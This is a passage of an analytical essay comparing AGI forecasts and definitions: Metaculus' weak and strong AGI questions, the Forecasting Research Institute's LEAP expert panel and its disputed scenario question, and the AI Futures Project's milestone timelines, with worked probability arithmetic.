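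That method might not pass the Atari test. Pausing may be allowed, since the test limits hours of play, not hours of thought. But Astra also received information about its character's position, and the Atari test allows only what is on the screen. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark, but the run still suggests that a general model may be able to manage a much older game with simpler controls.

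Metaculus forecasters seemed to think that the game was not the only obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes, far less than the 100 hours in the weak question. In November 2025 the estimate was April 2026, about a year and a half before the weak question's median at the time. Only 62 people had answered, and a specialised program might be enough, but the gap between the dates suggests that forecasters expected it to take longer for one general system to pass all the tests and for somebody to announce it.

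Such a delay is plausible because developers have little reason to make the attempt, and the weak question may still be open for that reason. A good score in a 1980s game would not win many customers, and a company that claimed to have "weakly general AI" would invite an argument over definitions.

### The strong question and a model car

No existing chatbot contest includes the two-hour Turing test, so somebody would have to organise one that Metaculus' administrators consider well designed. One successful demonstration would be enough. The machine would need to hide its superhuman abilities as well as its weaknesses, because a contestant that translated a poem into eleven languages within seconds would obviously not be human.

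The knowledge test, MMLU by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers 57 subjects. It has become easy for leading models, which were averaging more than 90% by 2024. The version of the Metaculus question on Manifold also requires at least 75% in every subject, so faulty official answers in one subject could have kept the question from resolving. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, sets a minimum only for the average.

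AI could probably pass the programming test, APPS, too, but developers now prefer to report results on harder tests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI scored 53% on one of these, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, already well above the average expert forecast. To settle the criterion, someone would have to run APPS under the stated rules, which count only the model's first answer.

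In the remaining test, a robot has to build the Ferrari, or something comparable, without human control and from instructions written for people. The robot needs the right arms and hands as well as a good AI model, and progress on proofs or software does not provide that hardware. The robotics test and the lack of a suitable Turing test are probably why the strong question is still open.

### How the medians moved

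Both medians fell steeply in the early years. In 2020 the strong median was about fifty years away. The Decoder reported that the weak median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. For a while the forecast was even earlier, and it stood at 18 October 2025 when a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

That day passed without a qualifying system. The table gives later medians from dated copies of the two questions.

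| Date of copy | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The weak median moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI was not progressing slowly. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. For example, he had forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year before then.

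The passage of time can explain the whole drift. Let *F(s)* be the probability that forecasters originally gave to the event happening by date *s*. If *s* arrives and the event has not happened, the probability for a later date *t* becomes:

(*F(t)* − *F(s)*) / (1 − *F(s)*)

In August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Straight lines between these points imply about a 34% chance by 20 June 2026. Since the question was still open after that date, the new median should have been the old curve's 67% point, around May 2029, or perhaps the beginning of 2029 with a smoother curve. The actual median in Metaculus' June copy was June 2028. Forecasters had therefore become more optimistic than their earlier curve implied, even though the published median had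 moved later.

The same calculation gives a different result for the strong question. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By the end of October 2025, eight months passing without such a system would alone have moved the median to about the end of 2031, but it had moved to June 2033. Either forecasters became more pessimistic about the strong question over those months, or a different mix of people was answering it.

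Between July and October 2026 both medians moved earlier, the weak one by almost a year and the strong one by almost two. The passage of time alone can only push a median later, so forecasters must have been responding to something new. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during this period, and a run of mathematical results followed. The previous drift toward later dates had lasted less than a year, and it would have been wrong to read it as a sign that AI was stalling.

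### Too strict and too lax

Critics have argued, with good reason, that these criteria are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They are too strict for measuring AI's effect on office work or science. A system that did the work of every lawyer, programmer and physicist would transform the economy, but it would not meet the strong definition until a robot could also assemble a model car. The weak question similarly depends on an old game that doesn't matter to employers.

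Requiring AI to pass every test makes the forecast date later than requiring it to pass any single one. If four tests each had an independent 80% chance of being passed by a given year, the chance that all four were passed would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice the same advances help with several tests, so the true chance would be between 41% and 80%. Tests that nobody runs any more lower that chance further.

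The criteria are also too lax, because no test requires an original discovery or more than a few hours of work at a time. A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to manage a project for a month, choose a promising research problem or learn a company's habits. The user who created the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a "rigid model", one unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still pass. Traders put the chance that the question would prove too weak at 76%, but the market was small and its resolution depended on whether its creator would feel comfortable calling the system that passed AGI.

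These faults push the date in opposite directions. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest that checkable criteria make forecasts too early. This could happen if question writers choose tests that are easy to write down and leave out long projects and judgement. Consistent with this, the strong question's median in December 2024 was 2031, while AI researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey gave 2042 for machines that could do every task. But the gap could also arise because the survey's definition is much broader and its respondents were different people.

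The weak question fits the claim badly. In July 2026 its median date was August 2028, and Legg was giving his minimal AGI an even chance by 2028. Four tests that a graduate should find easy therefore had about the same forecast date as the whole range of cognitive tasks that most people can do. Checkable criteria make a date too early when they leave out difficult abilities, and too late when they include an irrelevant obstacle or a test that nobody wants to run. The weak question has both problems, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years cannot correct its date.

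Other forecasters have borrowed from the strong question. A 2022 tournament included superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier competitions, and asked them when a "unified AI system" would meet a similar list of tests. The list began with a two-hour adversarial Turing test and questions from many fields. Because the tests are similar, agreement between the tournament's forecasts and those on Metaculus would be little evidence that these are the right tests.

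### Do forecasters answer the fine print or the title?

All of this assumes that people read the criteria, and some do. One Manifold user bet play money against weak AGI in 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system.

Other forecasters seem to be thinking about AGI in general. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors" that might change a forecast. In October 2025, the page for the weak question displayed five. The most popular, with 27 votes, was a Chinese war with Taiwan. The second, with 22, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which was presumably a joke. The others concerned long chains of actions by AI agents, power and chip supplies, and contracts for computing power. None was about the Atari game, the only test that Mollick judged still unmet a few months later. Only a small minority of forecasters voted, so this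 is weak evidence.

A third Metaculus question gives stronger evidence that some forecasters do not apply the written criteria. It is about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in late October 2026 the median of its 357 forecasters was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, superintelligence would arrive in about January 2030, ten months before the "first general AI system". Medians from separate groups do not strictly add up, and a superintelligence might exist before any AI had the robotic abilities that the "general AI system" question requires. But it is more likely that many forecasters pictured something more capable than a system that passes the four tests when they read "weak AGI", or something less demanding than assembling the model Ferrari when they read "general AI system".

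A forecast based only on the title answers a question with no resolution criteria, however precise the fine print is. Such forecasts also make changes in the median hard to interpret. In the autumn of 2026, the strong median moved earlier by almost two years. Forecasters may have expected faster progress in robotics, or they may have seen impressive mathematics and concluded that AGI was closer.

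Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, tried to match the title more closely to the resolution criteria in another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* It keeps the conversation test but drops the robot, the game and the fixed sets of exam questions. The judges must understand current AI systems and know how they tend to fail, which makes it harder for a machine to pass by being charming or evasive. The title also describes the test, so someone who reads only the title will still have roughly the right event in mind.

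Even a long conversation is much shorter than a research project, and it rewards a machine for seeming human rather than for being useful. The test also requires expert judges and a developer willing to train a model to pass as a person, although most companies now train their models to say that they are AI.

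## The LEAP panel: human level decided by expert vote

The Forecasting Research Institute has a written definition of AGI but no tests for it. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members forecast when most of them will agree that a system meets the definition. The panel has answered a new set of questions roughly once a month since June 2025. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

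### Who is on the panel

The institute recruited the kind of experts policymakers would consult about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Of these experts, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys, or waves. The institute also recruited superforecasters and members of the American public to compare their answers with the experts'.

| Group | Members | Where the institute looked for them |
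|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, and people at economics conferences on AI |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Think tanks and other institutions that lead the debate on AI policy |
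| Superforecasters | 60 | A company's list of people who did very well in forecasting tournaments |
| General public | 1,400 | Committed participants in the institute's earlier studies |

Not every panelist answers every survey, and 277 experts answered the second, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). That is about a tenth as many as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can tell a change of opinion from a change of respondents. It also pays experts about 167 dollars per survey and offers prizes for accuracy, while AI Impacts has paid people only for taking part. The prizes probably do little to improve forecasts about 2050, because nobody will know the answer for decades. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the typical superforecaster spent 90.

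People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement strongly interested in AI risks, compared with 14% of the original invitation list. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of the list. The institute weights the answers to correct for these differences, and Murphy and colleagues found that the weights barely changed the results. The four expert groups also gave similar forecasts, so the panel's exact mix of professions probably matters less than one might expect.

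### What would count as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard for comparison is how professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. It could therefore cost 500 dollars to do legal work for which a human lawyer costs 100.

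A system must pass in every occupation, though it can fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each. If it outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but was a mediocre psychotherapist, it would not be AGI. The allowance for failed tasks could matter just as much. Deciding whether to print stories that might bring a lawsuit may be a small fraction of a newspaper editor's tasks, but also the hardest and the main reason for her salary. A system that couldn't make those decisions could still pass if they fell within the permitted tenth. The same applies to tasks that depend on learning from months of experience with particular clients.

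A footnote in the institute's summary of the results describes the target differently, as the first year when a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This wording raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the top, but it no longer requires success in every occupation. AI could meet either description first. The longer definition appears beside the results and is presumably the one that panellists saw, so anyone who quotes 2050 with the footnote's wording may be describing a different event from the one the panel forecast.

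### What the panel expects

Assuming a majority agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The range from 2039 to 2065 represents the uncertainty of a typical expert and leaves out disagreement between experts. The institute usually asks each expert to name a year for each of the three probabilities, then publishes the median year for each probability. Across the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts and individual uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI forecasts are similar, the panel's combined opinions are spread much more widely than 2039 to 2065.

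The panel expects AI to keep improving before the 2040s. The median expert forecast was 2030 for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2028. Both groups therefore expect about two decades between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that most panellists will call AGI. The requirement to succeed in every non-physical occupation could explain much of that gap.

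The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights omit the answers, so it is unclear whether panellists named continual learning. Two earlier questions give some indirect evidence. In the first wave, panellists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, and the institute turned common answers into a list for the second wave. The list included invented facts, shallow reasoning and "lack of long-term memory", meaning that systems cannot retain and use information across sessions or long interactions. Memory is only part of continual learning, since a system could keep perfect notes on every client without getting better at serving them. The list also doesn't show how many panellists think the memory problem must be solved before AGI arrives.

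The panel's dates may be too late, judging by its record on shorter-term questions. In the same wave, experts predicted that the longest software task a model could complete with 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd also found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had.

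Superforecasters seem to have noticed that earlier forecasts were too cautious. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. Their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 also rose about twice as much as the experts' did over nine months. Still, a forecaster who is too cautious about software benchmarks may not be too cautious about AGI, which also depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly.

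### From a conditional date to an ordinary one

The panel's median of 2050 is a conditional median, because it assumes that a majority will agree before 2100. To find the overall chance by a given year, let *p* be the probability that the event happens before 2100, and let *G(t)* be the probability that it happens by year *t* if it happens before 2100 at all. The overall probability is:

*F(t)* = *p* × *G(t)*

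A forecaster who held all of the median expert's views would have a *p* of 80% and a *G* of 50% in 2050, so her overall chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. She would think it more likely than not that most panellists will still say in 2050 that AGI does not exist.

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
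| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional median is the year when *F* reaches 50%, which happens when *G*, her conditional distribution, reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the percentages she gives for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts her unconditional median in about 2057. The 2047 median for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey is not conditional on the event happening before 2100, so 2057 is a fairer comparison than 2050.

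The correction grows quickly as *p* falls. A forecaster whose *p* is 60% would have to use the 83rd percentile of her conditional distribution. One whose *p* is 40% would have no median before 2100, but she could still give 2050 as her conditional median. Someone who thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century can therefore appear to agree on the date with someone who is certain that it will.

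This arithmetic works for one person but not necessarily for a panel. The institute takes the median of everyone's *p* and the median of everyone's years separately, so the two medians may come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three with the same published medians as LEAP.

| Forecaster | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
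|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2070 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 2035 | 85% | 68% |
| C | 30% | 2050 | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 20%. Other invented panels with the same medians would give more than 40%. The conditional median also gives equal weight to the years from forecaster C, who doubts the event will happen this century, and forecaster A, who is certain it will. To find what the panel thinks about 2050, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers before combining the results. The 40% describes a hypothetical person with the median views, and it may differ noticeably from the panel's actual opinion.

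The hypothetical median expert gives a little over a 20% chance that most panellists will agree by 2040 that AGI exists, but experts on average give a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will at least match that of a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is built from medians and the second is an average. The gap also makes sense because AI could transform society before it masters every office job.

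### The scenario question

In the first wave, panellists considered three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert forecast 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

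The institute's paper originally presented these figures as probabilities, such as a "23% chance" that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. But a forecast of how many people will choose a scenario is different from the chance that it will happen, or even that it will win the vote.

Suppose Dana is almost sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 60% of panellists will choose moderate and 40% rapid. She answers 40% for rapid, although she thinks the chance that rapid will be the most popular choice is perhaps 2%. Emil thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will fit the rapid scenario so well that everyone chooses it, and a 60% chance that nobody does. The average share he expects is also 40%, so he gives the same answer as Dana even though he thinks rapid is far more likely to win. If Dana instead expected 60% of panellists to choose rapid,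 she would answer 60% and be almost certain that rapid would win.

Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, comparing it to an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thought an eruption was 51% likely should apparently answer 100%, because the experts would all agree either way.

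The volcano example depends on the scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues score this kind of answer by its squared error, so the best strategy is to give the average of the possible outcomes, which for the volcano is 51%, the same as the probability. A vote share and a probability can therefore match when everyone will vote the same way, as Emil expects, but they differ when voters will split. The three scenarios made a split likely, because AI could be ahead of the moderate scenario in software and behind it in household robotics, and panellists would have to decide which mattered more.

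Few respondents are likely to have worked this out. The blogger titotal pointed out that the question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread it. The researchers themselves had confused the versions, so many respondents probably had too. Some of the answers behind the 23% are probably vote shares and others probabilities, and no one can now separate them.

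The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how respondents understood the question. Members of the team also defended the design to titotal, arguing that a question about the panel's future votes can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They added that this was a single question and that each of the paper's main findings had other support. titotal accepted that the rest of the paper did not depend on the question, but replied that many readers would care about it most because it was one of only a few about general AI progress.

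titotal suggested asking panellists directly how likely each scenario is, then how likely the panel is to choose it, and how many colleagues would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The institute could score answers about the panel's votes, while the direct question would record what experts believe about AI.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress. It includes robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. No scenario described AI hardly improving, so respondents may have treated the slow one as the minimum and raised their other expectations to match. One of the paper's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, and that some had said the slow scenario was already reality. The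 size of any such effect is unknown, because there was no second version of the question with a lower baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use the slow and rapid progress scenarios, but in a way that does not require panellists to guess how their colleagues will vote. For *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists assumed that one scenario had come true and forecast what would follow. They expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress.

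### Voting on a vague target

The AGI question of 2026 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because panellists gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. This is a real probability, but the event is still a vote. Let *a* be the chance that AGI exists by some date, *h* the chance that the panel says so if it does, and *f* the chance that the panel says so if it does not. The chance of a majority is then:

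*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster gives a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forecaster expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 36%, compared with the 23% chance of rapid progress itself. With AGI, the chance of a positive verdict could easily be lower than the chance of AGI, if experts need several years of evidence before most of them will agree.

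Voting has a large advantage over a fixed list of tests. Metaculus forecasters, who work from such a list, still have to consider a chatbot medal that nobody awards any more. Experts voting in 2045 could use the best evidence available then, including kinds that no question writer in 2026 would have anticipated. They could also reject a system that met the wording through a trick. The definition gives voters a human standard, a price limit and a fixed year for comparison, so they would have more than the term itself to judge by.

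But no voter could check the definition in full. There are hundreds of non-physical occupations, and few people know what a 90th-percentile actuary or court interpreter could do in 2025, so most voters would have to rely on a general impression. If AI still fell short in one profession, a strict voter could vote no, while a more relaxed voter might treat the gap as minor. Responses to the slow scenario suggest how widely such judgments can differ. Bouchard considered that scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", yet some panellists thought AI had already reached it in 2025.

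The result also depends on who votes. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so many will have retired by 2050 and none is likely to be voting in 2099. Panellists therefore have to predict the opinions of people the institute has not yet recruited, and somebody would have to keep the panel running for decades. A close vote could also depend on whether the votes are weighted, since policy researchers made up 35% of the experts in the first three waves but the institute's weights reduce their share to a quarter.

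The meaning of "AGI" could also drift further, and future experts may hold AI to a higher standard than the written one. Suppose one panellist expects a system to meet the definition in 2035 but thinks most experts will refuse to call it AGI until 2050. Another expects the first such system in 2050 and thinks experts will recognise it at once. Both would answer 2050, though they disagree by fifteen years about when the technology will arrive. The institute could tell these forecasts apart by also asking panellists when, in their own judgement, a system will first meet the definition.

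## The AI Futures Project: a series of milestones instead of one

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term "AGI". Its forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, give dates for a series of narrower milestones and use "AGI" loosely for the whole series. In November 2026 they all expected AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development.

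### The definitions

The definitions in the table come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of how AI might automate its own development.

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Does all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does all of that company's AI research, making its human researchers obsolete |
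| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

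The first three milestones concern a single industry, so an AI that met all of them might still do badly in other fields, such as medicine. TED-AI and ASI cover cognitive work in general but, unlike AI Impacts' definitions, do not include manual work. The project calls its step from research ability to general ability "very rough", so its dates for TED-AI and ASI have weaker support than its dates for coding.

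The definitions of SIAR and ASI make sense only on a scale where equal gaps mean equal differences in ability. If the median researcher scores 100 and the best scores 140, a SIAR has to score 220, which is 140 plus twice the gap of 40. For AI research, one possible scale is how much a researcher gets out of each experiment. Law and psychiatry have no agreed scale of this kind, so people could argue for years about whether AI had become superintelligent.

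The project also describes the first two milestones by what a company would prefer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a SAR has roughly arrived when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

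These preferences are easier to satisfy than the definitions in the table. Suppose a company's AI could write ten useful programs a month alone, its engineers could write four alone, and together they could write eighteen. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but it has a good reason to keep them, so AI has not replaced the coding staff. A forecast of full replacement should therefore have a later date than a forecast of the company's preference.

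### The latest dates

The project has published several updates since December 2025. The medians for the automated coder come from its April update. Those for the SAR come from the November update and from Lifland's summary of his change of mind, which Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| When the forecast applied | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
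| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly again. By November their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

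The November forecasts assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI development by much. The group settled on such a condition only in August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Before then, its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some forecasters assumed there would be none. The April and November medians may therefore be estimates of slightly different things.

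The condition can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a one-in-three chance to a slowdown that would rule out SAR by then. Her overall chance is 40%, so her unconditional median is later than 2027, even though her published median, which assumes no slowdown, is not.

### Why the gaps are so short

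Kokotajlo's median for SAR before November was only about half a year after his April median for the automated coder. In November, the forecasters thought AI might go from taking over AI research to doing all white-collar work within months. They expect short gaps because they assume AI will speed up AI research.

In the project's model, an automated coder lets a company run experiments faster. The experiments lead to better AI, which also has better "research taste", the project's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this as well, the company has a SAR and no longer has to wait for people. Kokotajlo thinks AI may reach this point even without learning on the job as people do.

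Two obstacles could slow the process. Good ideas become harder to find, and a company has only so much computing power for experiments, so faster coding helps less and less. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Let *b* be the time AI takes to double its effect on research speed, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take:

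6 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + *b*⁴) months

That is about 17 months if *b* is 0.7 and about 45 months if *b* is 1.2. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* used a *b* of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model with Lifland's settings, the median case had a *b* of 1.2, and *b* was below 1 in only 38% of simulations. These figures leave out growth in computing power, which would shorten the doublings.

The project's forecasters are therefore uncertain how soon superintelligence would follow the automated coder. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would follow within one year and a 60% chance within three. The model gave 26% and 43%. He raised these figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In August the group also began to allow for the time a company needs to train a new AI with improved methods, which made the shortest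 gaps less likely.

By November the forecasters thought that AI was already speeding up research considerably. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

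METR's estimate is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and at the lower end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. When the group kept only the simulations that matched a contribution of 1.7, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler methods that ignore any further acceleration gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of those methods also use Anthropic's data or reports from its staff, so their agreement with METR's estimate is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

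Zvi accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He uses the project's definition, so his disagreement with it is about speed.

### Where "2034" came from

In January 2026 the press reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* and tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Romanian and a Croatian report, both relay a Guardian article. They say that the date for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and they give 2034 as the date for superintelligence. A reader who took both 2027 and 2034 as dates for "AGI" would calculate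 a seven-year delay from two different milestones.

They probably also come from different points on a distribution. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025*, one of AI 2027's authors says the scenario was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. The year 2034 was probably a median, which usually falls later than the mode in forecasts like these.

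The new year may not have been Kokotajlo's forecast either. After the articles appeared, the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). To reduce confusion, it also changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, and superintelligence took more than three years to follow in 57% of simulations, which is consistent with a date of about 2034 for superintelligence. The most likely explanation is that reporters mistook the website's result for Kokotajlo's own forecast.

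The forecasters' dates had moved later, but by much less than seven years. Before the new model, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, and in December 2025 his median for the automated coder was 2032. The superhuman coder is a somewhat higher standard, because it has to match a whole company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work thirty times faster and have thirty copies each. On a single definition, Lifland's forecast had therefore moved later by somewhat more than two years.

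Some of the change in the group's published forecasts also came long before the news reports. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's median from one method was 2027 in April 2025 and 2029 after an update in May. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and had since lengthened a little. At the end of January 2026, his 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

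### Task length and the automated coder

The early versions of the model dated the automated coder by extending METR's measurements of task length, which METR calls time horizons. METR fits a curve to each model's results on software tasks that skilled people have timed. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is:

*P(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

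The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The number *β* describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

To get a date from these measurements, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon an automated coder needs. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years of human work. He then lowered the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change would have moved his date earlier even if AI had improved exactly as he expected.

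In April, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, and the project lists several other causes. METR had released a new version of its test, and the group added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4. The project does not say how much each cause contributed, but a rough calculation that assumes a constant doubling time can separate the effects of the two largest.

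Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which saves about nine months at the old rate and six at the new one. Starting from a horizon of three hours, about what the Mythos preview reached in May, an AI needs a little over nine doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours and eleven to reach three years. The faster rate saves 1.5 months per doubling, or between 14 and 16 months in total. On these figures, the lower requirement accounts for about a third of the combined effect. In the full model, later doublings come faster, which would make both savings smaller.

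Lifland's median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's, although the project reports no change in Lifland's requirement. This supports the conclusion that the requirement was the smaller cause.

The horizon a forecaster requires for an automated coder could still matter more than it did in April. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it might need to be 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings. At four months per doubling, forecasters who agreed on every measurement could differ by more than three years about when the automated coder will arrive. Lifland and colleagues add that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

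For this reason the group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If *U* is today's uplift, *V* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time of *U* − 1, the wait is:

*d* × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated *U* at 2, *V* at 20 and *d* at five months, which gives a wait of about 21 months, until around May 2028. The full model's median for *V* is 32, but using it would add less than four months. The requirement therefore matters much less than it does with time horizons.

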